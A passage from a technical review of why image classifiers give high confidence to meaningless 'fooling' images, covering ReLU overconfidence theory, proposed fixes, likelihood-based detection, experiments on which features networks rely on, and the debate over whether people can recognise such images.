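where x_l is a training example, c_kl is its learned weight for the category, and γ sets how quickly its influence fades. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero. The logits are then nearly equal, and softmax gives each of the K categories about 1/K.

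Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training example and C the largest total difference between two categories' weights. Every category's probability is within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log( C / log(1 + Kε) ).

For ten categories with γ = 1 and C = 100, a distance of about 2.64 keeps every probability between 9% and 11%.

The same locality makes these networks poor classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues note that RBF units do not tolerate significant transformations of the input and so generalise badly. Their shallow RBF network had an average confidence of only 60.6% on ordinary test digits. It misclassified 55.4% of perturbed digits, though with an average confidence of 1.2%. They also tried similar but deeper networks, but every version that resisted perturbations had a high error rate on its training data.

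### Pixels have limits

The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, but pixel values run from 0 to 1, so it does not prove that even one valid fooling image exists. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and also ran an experiment. They generated uniform random noise and found the smallest factor, 1 or above, by which they had to multiply it for a network's confidence to reach 99.9%. Then they clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range and counted how many images still had a confidence above 95%. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories).

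| Training data | Median scaling factor | Above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The first column of figures supports the theorem and shows that the distance it requires can be quite short, at least for MNIST. The second column shows that valid but meaningless images with high confidence are easy to make. The theorem does not explain these images, because clipping moves an image off the straight line that the proof follows. Clipping also changes the image considerably. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the pixel values end up at the maximum, which leaves a bright image with scattered coloured specks.

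Another test in the same paper fits Goodfellow and colleagues' account better. Hein and colleagues started from smoothed noise, on which the four networks had average confidences of 46% to 83%. A gradient search that changed each value by at most 0.3 raised the average to 100.0% on all four. The search made many small changes in a well-chosen direction and didn't need large scaling. The almost black images from SPOOF don't depend on scaling either.

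The theorem also doesn't specify which category receives high confidence. It shows only that some category does in each direction, whereas Nguyen and colleagues looked for an image for every category on the list. Most directions could lead to the same few labels without contradicting the proof.

### Other activation functions and transformers

The proof covers the version of LeNet that Nguyen and colleagues fooled, which uses ReLU. It also covers networks such as ResNet-50 that use batch normalisation, because after training this step multiplies and shifts each value by fixed constants. The theorem does not strictly apply to AlexNet, the network behind most of the 2014 results, because AlexNet divides each unit's output by a quantity that depends on the outputs of neighbouring units, and this operation is not piecewise affine.

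This result does not cover transformers, for a similar reason. They use layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. The values 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 20, 40 and 60. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that everything computed after such a step stays bounded, including the logits. Confidence therefore cannot come arbitrarily close to 1, however large the input.

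Fooling images do not require logits that grow without limit, because a bounded confidence can still be very high. A standard vision transformer of the ViT-B/16 size normalises 768 values just before its last layer. Leaving aside a learned rescaling, the resulting vector has a length of about 27.7. If the weight vectors of two categories differ by a vector of length 1, their logits can differ by up to 27.7, which is enough for a confidence that rounds to 100%. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, ViT-B/16 was the easiest of three networks to fool with static.

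Many transformers also replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that multiplies t by Φ(t), the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The two functions are nearly equal far from zero. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) gives the gap between them as |t|Φ(−|t|) for ordinary GELU, which is about 0.16 at t = 1, 0.004 at t = 3 and one millionth at t = 5. A GELU network without normalisation should therefore behave much like a ReLU network on very large inputs, although the proof would need extending because the network's pieces are no longer exactly affine. *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) likewise finds that GELU outputs stay bounded after normalisation but can grow without it.

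Sigmoid units only output values between 0 and 1, so the logits stay bounded too. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument depends less on the choice of unit, because it requires a network to be roughly linear only over the range of valid pixels. They note that people tune sigmoid networks to work mostly in their nearly linear range.

### Changing the last layer

Since corrections after the softmax cannot remove the effect in ReLU networks, several groups changed the part of the network that produces the logits.

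Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, treated the weights of the last layer as uncertain. Training normally yields one value for each weight. A Bayesian method keeps a range of plausible values, here a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and averages the predictions over it. For two categories, this is roughly the same as replacing the logit gap μ · φ with

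z = μ · φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ),

where φ is the list of features that the earlier layers compute. When the input is very large, the features grow in proportion to it. The top of the fraction grows at the same rate, but so does the bottom, and the ratio levels off. With a single feature, a mean weight of 1 and a variance of 1, the confidence is 0.70 when the feature is 1 and 0.83 when it is 10, and it rises hardly any further. Without the averaging, the same network would give 0.731 and 0.99995.

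The method can be added to a network after training and does not change which of two categories the network chooses. It also lowers confidence on familiar images. In a test on two MNIST digit classes, it reduced average confidence from 100% to 67.5% on noise scaled up 100 times, and from 99.9% to 79.4% on real digits.

The proof covers only classification into two categories. Kristiadi and colleagues tested more categories, using noise scaled up 2,000 times, and concluded that the Bayesian methods all performed well, but their results varied between datasets. With a Bayesian last layer, average confidence on the noise was 17.4% for CIFAR-10 and 5.9% for CIFAR-100, but 99.9% for MNIST. Treating the weights of all layers as uncertain reduced the MNIST figure to 55.6% with the better of two methods. The researchers had set the strength of the effect partly by its performance on uniform noise,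 which makes noise a favourable test.

Even in the two-category case, the confidence levels off below 1, but not necessarily near one half. The same three researchers addressed this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). In an ordinary Bayesian ReLU network, the variance of the logit grows with the square of the distance from the data, so they added a component whose variance grows with the cube. The denominator of z then grows faster than its numerator, so z shrinks to zero and the model becomes as uncertain as possible.

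Rashid and colleagues kept ordinary weights and added a "none" category whose logit is a weighted sum of the squared features, with only positive weights. The other logits are weighted sums of the unsquared features. If an original category's logit is 3φ and the new one is 0.1φ², the original logit is larger at φ = 10 (30 against 10), the two are equal at φ = 30, and the new one is larger at φ = 100 (1,000 against 300). The researchers proved that with this addition, confidence in an original category cannot tend to 1 as the input grows. For ReLU networks, they also proved that scaling up almost any input eventually gives "none" the highest logit.

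The test used noise scaled up 10,000 times and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. Standard networks accepted 99.4% to 100% of the noise, and the new networks accepted none. Networks with an ordinary "none" category accepted between 0% and 100%, depending on the dataset and how the noise was scaled.

Within the normal range of pixel values, the squared features made little difference. Averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images, the standard CIFAR-10 network accepted 51.1%, the version with an ordinary "none" category 5.7% and the version with the new one 6.0%. Most of the benefit came from the 300,000 varied images used as training examples of "none". Neither test included images optimised to fool the network, so there is little evidence that the guarantee helps against fooling images with valid pixels.

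*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) obtains a similar guarantee by combining the classifier with a second network that estimates whether an input comes from the training distribution. Restricting the signs of that network's last-layer weights ensures that confidence falls as an input moves far from the training data. Hein and colleagues' own remedy, training on noise, can lower confidence on valid images, but it leaves the network piecewise affine, so the theorem still applies.

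### Whether a generative model would reject fooling images

A more general remedy would be the generative model that Nguyen and colleagues suggested, which could discount the label of an image with a low p(x). Goodfellow and colleagues tested a deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that can also classify, and found that its error rate on MNIST was 0.88% on the original digits and 97.5% on perturbed ones. This shows that generative training alone does not make the labels reliable, but Goodfellow and colleagues did not test whether p(x) could have exposed the perturbed digits.

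Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested p(x) directly. Much of their work used Glow, a normalising flow. A flow is a reversible function f that turns an image into a list of numbers with a simple known distribution, usually a bell curve. This makes it possible to calculate the density of any image exactly:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

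The first term measures how typical the list of numbers is, and the second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Nalisnick and colleagues report the result in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher density.

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, needed 3.464 bits per value to encode new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.389 for the house numbers in SVHN. Across the 3,072 values in an image, the unfamiliar house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits on average, which means the model gave them a higher likelihood. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits, which took 1.833 bits per value, against 2.958 for clothing. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same pattern, and averaging five Glow models changed almost nothing. Images of a single uniform colour took the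 fewest bits, at 0.589 per value.

The preference runs in only one direction, since a model trained on the house numbers of SVHN does not favour CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to the pixel values, which have similar averages in the two datasets but vary less in SVHN. SVHN images therefore lie closer to the centre of the distribution, where the density is higher. The derivation is approximate and holds for a simplified version of Glow, but they confirmed its prediction that moving an image's pixels towards mid-grey raises its density.

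The densest point of a distribution can be unlike almost all of its samples. In a standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, yet almost every random sample lies about 55 units away from it. Probability is density multiplied by volume, so a spike with a density of 100 and a width of 0.0001 holds only 1% of the probability. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) use this to explain why flows assign high density to simple images but never generate them. Simple images vary in fewer independent ways than complex ones, so a model can place high density in a thin region around them while giving that region almost no probability.

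This explanation does not show why the ridge forms where it does. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is much the same in many kinds of picture, and learn little about content. Changing the flow's design to favour content improved detection. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reports the same problem in diffusion models, and notes that an image's density closely tracks how well ordinary software can compress it.

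These experiments used ordinary images, not fooling images, but the link with compression suggests how well the proposal would work. Static hardly compresses, so a generative model would probably assign it a low likelihood, as Nguyen and colleagues hoped. But their CPPN images are full of symmetry and repetition, and the nearly blank images from later searches are simpler still. A model that assigns higher likelihoods to simpler images could rate both above real photographs.

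A better model of the training data would not necessarily help. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an exact formula. Let P be the familiar data, Q the unfamiliar data and M the model. The average log density of familiar images minus that of unfamiliar ones is

D(Q‖M) − D(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P).

D measures the mismatch between two distributions and is never negative, and H is entropy, a measure of how varied the data are. A perfect model makes D(P‖M) zero. But if D(Q‖M) is 1,000 bits and the unfamiliar data have 3,000 bits less entropy than the familiar data, the result is 1,000 − 3,000 = −2,000 bits, and the unfamiliar images still get the higher density.

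Later detectors therefore don't rely on density alone. Kamkari and colleagues accept an image as familiar only if its density is high and the model allows it to vary in many independent ways. Their detector matched or beat the best earlier ones built on the same models. Kim and Yoon add noise to each input before measuring its density, with more noise for inputs that look less like the stored training examples. The extra noise raises the entropy of unfamiliar inputs, so they get lower densities than familiar ones, as expected. The method worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise.

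In that version, the density model's only information about an image's content comes from a comparison with stored examples. Kim and Yoon make this comparison using the features of a separate, pretrained network. Someone who wanted a fooling image to pass could target those features, much as Gupta, Pandya and colleagues did with DINOv3.

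## Experiments on which image features drive the classification

A fooling image proves that some pattern is sufficient for a label, but not that the network relies on that pattern when it classifies a photograph. In photographs, outline, surface texture, colour and background usually all indicate the same label, so researchers have to alter photographs or training sets and measure the change in accuracy to find out which features a network relies on.

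### Regularities and accidents

A pattern that looks meaningless to people may be a regularity of the dataset, meaning that it occurs more often in pictures of one category, including pictures the network has never seen. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appeared in a picture when a dermatologist already suspected cancer. Alternatively, the pattern may be an accident of one network, caused by its random starting weights or by coincidences in its training examples. The two explanations predict different results.

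| Test | Regularity of the dataset | Accident of one network |
|---|---|---|
| Show the pattern to a separately trained network | Often the same label | Rarely the same label |
| Train a new network on the patterns alone and test it on ordinary photographs | Accuracy well above chance | Accuracy near chance |
| Train on more data from the same source | The pattern stays useful | The pattern tends to disappear |

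The last row follows from simple arithmetic. If dark corners have no real connection with the label "lion", the correlation between the two in a sample of n pictures will still typically differ from zero by about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 pictures, 0.01 for 10,000 and 0.001 for a million. A network therefore gains less from using the coincidence as the sample grows. If the true correlation is 0.05, the measured value approaches 0.05 as the sample grows, and extra pictures only make the link easier to learn. More photographs from the same skin clinics would likewise contain more rulers. Removing such a regularity requires adding pictures from a different source or altering the existing ones to break the link.

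This argument applies to coincidences in the sample, but more photographs may do little to change how a network behaves on static, which resembles none of them. Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks holds for a training set of any size.

Transfer is the weaker of the first two tests, because two networks can learn different regularities from the same data. The evolved images of 2014 had mixed results on this test, transferring much better between two networks with the same architecture than between AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

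### Removing most of a photograph

Carter and colleagues' main experiment removed as much of a photograph as possible while the network stayed confident of its label. The procedure is as follows:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn with the dataset's average colour, and record the network's confidence in its original label.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss does the least damage.
3. Repeat until every pixel is masked.
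4. Restore the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches a chosen threshold.

Carter and colleagues call the pixels restored in the last step a sufficient input subset. On CIFAR-10, where a picture has 1,024 pixels, three convolutional networks needed an average of 2.2% to 2.5% of them, or about 22 to 26 pixels, for 99% confidence. An ImageNet picture for the network Inception v3 has 89,401 pixels, and the full procedure would take about four billion runs of the network, so the researchers used the gradient to choose 100 pixels to mask at a time. Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of the picture for 90% confidence.

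In a photograph of a pizza, the surviving pixels lay mostly on the shape of the plate and the table. They included bamboo in a photograph of a giant panda and sky in one of a traffic light. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they clustered along the borders, which the researchers took as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But the search method also affects where these pixels fall. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version favoured the edges more than the full procedure did, and a cluster along the bottom edge for one network moved towards the centre when the researchers broke ties at random. One picture can also contain several sufficient subsets of pixels, so finding one does not show that the network depends on it when given the whole picture.

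People struggled to classify the pictures from the remaining pixels. Four participants sorted 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, all of which the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence, into the ten categories. With 5% of the pixels left, the participants were right 19.2% of the time, against 10% for guessing. They reached 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half. The sample is small, but the gap is large, since people get about 94% right on whole pictures. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers similarly found, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, that features that determine a network's label only narrow the options for people.

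The network ResNet18 labelled 94.8% of the test pictures correctly from the selected 5% of pixels, almost the same as from whole pictures. The three networks' average confidence rose by 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points. When the researchers kept a random 5% of pixels instead, accuracy fell to chance.

They then trained new networks on the reduced pictures and tested them on reduced pictures of the same kind. The table compares their accuracy with that of networks trained and tested on whole pictures.

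| Pixels kept in training and test pictures | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Inception v3 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Selected (5% for CIFAR-10, 10% for ImageNet) | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| Random (5% for CIFAR-10, 10% for ImageNet) | 51.3% | 64.5% |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels carry real statistical patterns of the datasets. The ImageNet results support this conclusion less strongly than the CIFAR-10 results do. On ImageNet, a network trained on random pixels came within seven percentage points of the accuracy of one trained on selected pixels, and it did slightly better when the correct label only had to be among the five highest-scoring ones (85.4% against 83.7%). A tenth of the pixels, even when chosen at random, apparently preserves much of the information a network needs.

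The arrangement of the selected pixels may also reveal the first network's prediction, because that network used its prediction to select the pixels in the test pictures too. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) demonstrates that the shape of a mask alone can reveal the category, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how retrained networks exploit such masks when the removed pixels are all set to one fixed value.

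The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this suspicion. ResNet20, a much smaller network than ResNet18, gets 92.5% accuracy on whole pictures, but it got 94.9% when trained and tested on the pixels that ResNet18 had selected. ResNet18 gets 95.2% on whole pictures, but it dropped to 92.5% on the pixels that ResNet20 had selected. Each new network came close to the whole-picture accuracy of the network that had selected its pixels, as would be expected if the selection revealed that network's predictions. Retraining therefore shows that the remaining pixels contain information about the label, but some of that information may come from the selection rather than the photograph.

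Networks that had already been trained mostly misclassified each other's reduced pictures. A second ResNet18, trained from different starting weights, labelled only 25.8% of the first one's pictures correctly, and networks of two other designs managed 29.2% and 27.5%. We would expect such low transfer if the accident explanation were right. Carter and colleagues instead take it as evidence that the data contain many sufficient patterns and that each network learns to use its own. Their experiment cannot decide between the two interpretations, because the leak could also explain why retraining succeeded.

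### Training on patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by testing their new networks on untouched photographs. They used perturbed images instead of fooling images, and aimed to show that the invisible changes alter features that help to classify real pictures.

Their definitions use two categories, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that

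E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

for some positive ρ. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst permitted change to each image:

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ,

where γ is positive and the minimum runs over all permitted small changes δ. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose a feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of pictures. The first average is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an invisible change can reverse the feature in every picture, the second average is −1. Ordinary training rewards a feature for the first average alone, so it has no reason to prefer a visible outline to an invisible pattern that predicts equally well.

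To test whether real datasets contain such features, the researchers built training sets that look wrongly labelled. For example, they altered a picture of a dog slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this to every training picture, trained a new network on the result and tested it on the original test photographs. They chose the wrong labels at random in one version, and in the other they gave all pictures from the same category the same wrong label.

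On CIFAR-10, the new networks labelled 63.3% of the photographs correctly when trained on random labels and 43.7% when trained on fixed ones, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% after normal training. The fixed labels are the harder test because a network that relied on the visible animals would learn to label dogs as cats, and would then mislabel every ordinary dog.

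The regularity explanation predicts this result, which is hard to reconcile with accidents alone. The researchers also trained networks of five designs on altered pictures made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbed images. Transfer between networks thus seems to depend partly on how far they learn the same brittle features.

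With random labels, a little visible information can leak into the training set, although Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh, who measured only a small effect on accuracy. Another possible objection is that the new network copies the old one. In a reply published with *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a comment on their paper, they answer that the result holds across different network designs, so the new network cannot be copying weights. It could copy features, but these would help on real photographs only if they were useful there.

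Some adversarial images exploit only accidental peculiarities of one classifier. Nakkiran (2019) constructed such images in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. They do not transfer to other classifiers, and a new network trained on them does not learn to classify photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and claim only that non-robust features are enough to produce adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, adds that people may miss such features because their eyesight is not sharp enough or because they cannot take in fine detail spread across a whole image. If so, the fact that a pattern means nothing to people is not evidence that it is noise.

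It is uncertain how far this applies to fooling images. None of these studies ran the matching experiment, which would train a new network only on evolved images, using the first network's labels, and test it on photographs. Evolved images transfer only partly between networks, which suggests that they exploit a mixture of regularities in the data and accidents of a particular network. Gradient ascent on robust classifiers produces recognisable pictures, which also fits the account.

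### Learning from a single pixel

Ilyas and colleagues had to infer that useful but invisible features exist. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) added such a feature themselves, so they knew what it was. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 224 by 224 pixels and replaced one of the 50,176 pixels in each. The new pixel's position and colour varied slightly around averages fixed for each category. They then used these pictures to train two standard convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, which had been pretrained on ImageNet.

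Both networks were nearly perfect on new pictures that contained the pixel for their category. When the pixel came from another category, accuracy fell to chance or below, so the networks often classified by the pixel and ignored the object. Without a planted pixel, accuracy was near chance for VGG-16 and somewhat better for ResNet-101.

In another experiment, VGG-16 was trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures until it labelled nearly 90% correctly, then trained further on pictures with the pixel. It still came to depend on the pixel, scoring 0% when the pixel came from the wrong category and close to chance when there was none. When only three of the ten categories had a pixel, the network learned the other seven from their ordinary features while still depending entirely on the pixel for those three.

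A weaker signal also reduced accuracy. When 90% of the training pictures contained the pixel, accuracy on pictures without it was about 70%, compared with about 90% for a network trained without the pixel. Accuracy had still not fully recovered when 70% of the training pictures contained it. Weight decay, a standard method for reducing overfitting, made the loss of accuracy worse. The pixel is a regularity by construction, so a method that suppresses coincidences would not be expected to suppress it, and more pictures from the same source would contain more such pixels.

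The experiment shows that networks can learn to rely on a single pixel. Malhotra and colleagues suspect that popular datasets such as ImageNet have similar biases, but they did not look for them. Replacing the network's first layer with fixed filters modelled on the edge detectors in the visual cortex largely removed the pixel's influence, but somewhat reduced overall accuracy.

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, trained people and networks to sort artificial objects built from coloured patches into five categories. In one version, shape indicated the category in 80% of the training pictures, while the position of a single coloured patch indicated it in all of them. People still classified the objects by shape, but the networks relied more on features such as the patch as these became more predictive, even after earlier training had biased them towards shape.

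### Shape and texture in conflict

In natural photographs, the feature besides shape most likely to drive classification is texture, such as fur or scales. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images whose shape and texture conflict, using style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image combined the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%.

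The researchers made 1,280 such images from 16 categories, using only source pictures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly. Human observers saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The usual measure, shape bias, is

N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape counts the answers that match the shape and N_texture those that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out.

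People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. AlexNet, which was used to generate most of the 2014 fooling images, therefore relied on texture less than the other three networks.

Networks seem to prefer texture because of regularities in ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so cannot learn the layout of an object. These networks still had the right label among their top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. The researchers then repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the shapes but made the texture uninformative. On this new dataset, the small-patch networks reached only 10.0%, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The ResNet-50's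 design had not changed, but the repainting had broken the link between texture and label, which adding more photographs from the same source would have preserved.

### Texture reliance in recent tests

More recent papers dispute how much of the original result came from the test images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covers more area. The icons on the response screen were silhouettes, which may have steered people towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as training on repainted photographs did.

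Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time. They damaged shape by cutting pictures into a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces, and reduced texture by smoothing away fine detail while keeping the edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered pictures. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each kept.

| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
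|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIP with a ViT image encoder | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

The basic ResNet-50's accuracy collapsed when the shuffled pieces became small. Smoothing hurt it less, although it should have hurt it most if the network depended mainly on texture. The researchers interpret this as reliance on local shape, such as the form of an ear. This interpretation fits what Nguyen and colleagues inferred from repeated fox ears better than a pure texture account does. However, shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces, and smoothing leaves some texture behind. Modern networks are also often trained on images with alterations that resemble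 the shuffling, which may inflate their accuracy on this test.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found a further problem with the shape bias measure, which gives the same score to a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as to one that recognises 80% and 20%. With all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, convolutional networks recognised the shape in only 4% of the original conflict images and the texture in 21%. The researchers built a new test from 6,000 pictures in 20 categories, showing shape and texture separately. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original images. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two model families trained on much larger collections, preferred shape. But Kim and colleagues chose ten categories for their distinctive shapes and ten for their distinctive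 textures, so ResNet-50's even result partly reflects that balance.

The original test is still in use. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) applies it to its networks, and in *The Shape of Events* (2026), an ordinary baseline network still classifies the conflict images mainly by texture. That paper notes that preferring a feature in such images does not establish that a network strictly relies on it. What a network relies on also depends on the kind of images it is trained on. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on satellite and aerial pictures, it depended much more on texture, and on most of the medical datasets it depended heavily on colour.

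Newer training has thus made some networks more like people in what they need from a photograph, but not hard to fool. The ViT and CLIP models in these tests kept more than twice as much accuracy as the basic ResNet-50 after the finer shuffle, yet searches have found static or nearly blank images that fool networks of both kinds. How a network uses the evidence in a photograph is a separate matter from how it classifies an image that contains almost none.

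## Whether people can see what the network sees

Nguyen and colleagues wrote that evolution can produce images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but they did not ask anyone outside their team to look at them. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people shown such images often picked the network's label. Other psychologists then disputed how much people agreed with the network and what that agreement meant.

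### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone told participants about a machine that labels pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its answers. In the first experiment, about 200 people saw 48 of the evolved CPPN images, one at a time, each with two labels. One was AlexNet's label for that image, and the other was the label for one of the other 47 images, chosen at random.

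Participants chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement with AlexNet was above chance for 98% of participants and for 45 of the 48 images (94%).

A random wrong label can be easy to reject. Someone who sees a round golden shape may prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" because of the colour alone. In the second experiment, people therefore chose between AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". Agreement with AlexNet fell but stayed above chance, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can detect more than superficial resemblance.

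In the next two experiments, participants saw all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's label, and another answered the question "What is this?" The results were nearly identical, so the agreement did not depend on people trying to guess the machine's label. In the guessing version, AlexNet's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% by chance.

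For the images that look like static, the researchers reversed the task. Participants saw eight directly encoded images together, along with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and picked the image that matched best. For six of the eight images, participants picked the image more often for the network's label than for any other. Zhou and Firestone noticed that, on close inspection, these images often contain a small object near the centre.

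The table gives their counts of participants and images above chance, and the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues later calculated from the same data.

| Task | Expected from guessing | Average agreement | Participants above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% | 94% |
| Network's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% | 71% |
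| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% | 79% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% | 81% |
| Static, pick one of eight images | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% | 100% |

Zhou and Firestone did not think that participants recognised most of the images spontaneously, and doubted that people could name them without some idea of the options. But they argued that the networks were also limited to a fixed set of labels. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one, whereas a classifier's output cannot distinguish something that looks like a bagel from an actual bagel. On this view, people and networks may respond to some of the same features, and the networks' answers seem absurd partly because they cannot express this distinction.

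### Counting people and measuring agreement

Dujmović and colleagues objected first to how Zhou and Firestone counted participants as above chance. In the 48-label task, a person who guessed would match the network on one image on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it on two or more images as above chance, and half of those who matched it on exactly one.

For a blindfolded participant, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution with 48 trials and a probability of 1/48 on each. The chance of no match is 36.4%, of exactly one 37.2%, and of two or more 26.4%. The method would therefore count

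26.4% + ½ × 37.2% = 45%

of blindfolded participants as agreeing with the network. The real participants scored 88% and 90% on this measure, well above 45%, but on average they matched the network on fewer than five of the 48 images. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half of them.

The tasks can be compared by assuming that participants know the network's label for some share of the images and guess the rest at random. Agreement of 74.2% when choosing between the network's label and a random one would then mean that they knew 48% of the answers. The share falls to 23% when the alternative is the network's second choice, and to about 8% when there are 48 labels to choose from. Real answers do not divide so neatly into knowledge and guesses, but the fall suggests how much the random alternatives helped.

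The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* set a stricter standard, counting only participants whose individual scores were statistically distinguishable from chance. In the 48-label guessing task, 47.4% passed. Only 8.4% passed in the static task, but passing required at least five matches in eight trials, which only about one guesser in 800 would achieve if the trials were independent. According to the post, they were not fully independent because people could rule out images they had already used.

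eLife published the reviews of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues and named Firestone as a reviewer. One reviewer writes as an author of the 2019 study, so those comments are evidently Firestone's. Firestone defended the original count with an analogy. If somebody claims that a diet is totally ineffective, a researcher can measure average weight loss or count how many dieters lost any weight. If 95% lost some, the claim is false, even if the average loss was small. Firestone presented the 2019 study as a test of the words "totally unrecognizable" and quoted a message in which Nguyen agreed that the phrase might have been an overstatement.

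Dujmović and colleagues replied that the 2014 paper had said only that such images are possible and had acknowledged exceptions. They also pointed to larger claims in the 2019 paper, such as "surprisingly universal agreement with the machine's choices".

The count is a reasonable way to test whether the images contain any information that people can use, and they clearly do. The average is a better measure of how much they contain, and it was low in the 48-label task.

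### Competing labels and other images

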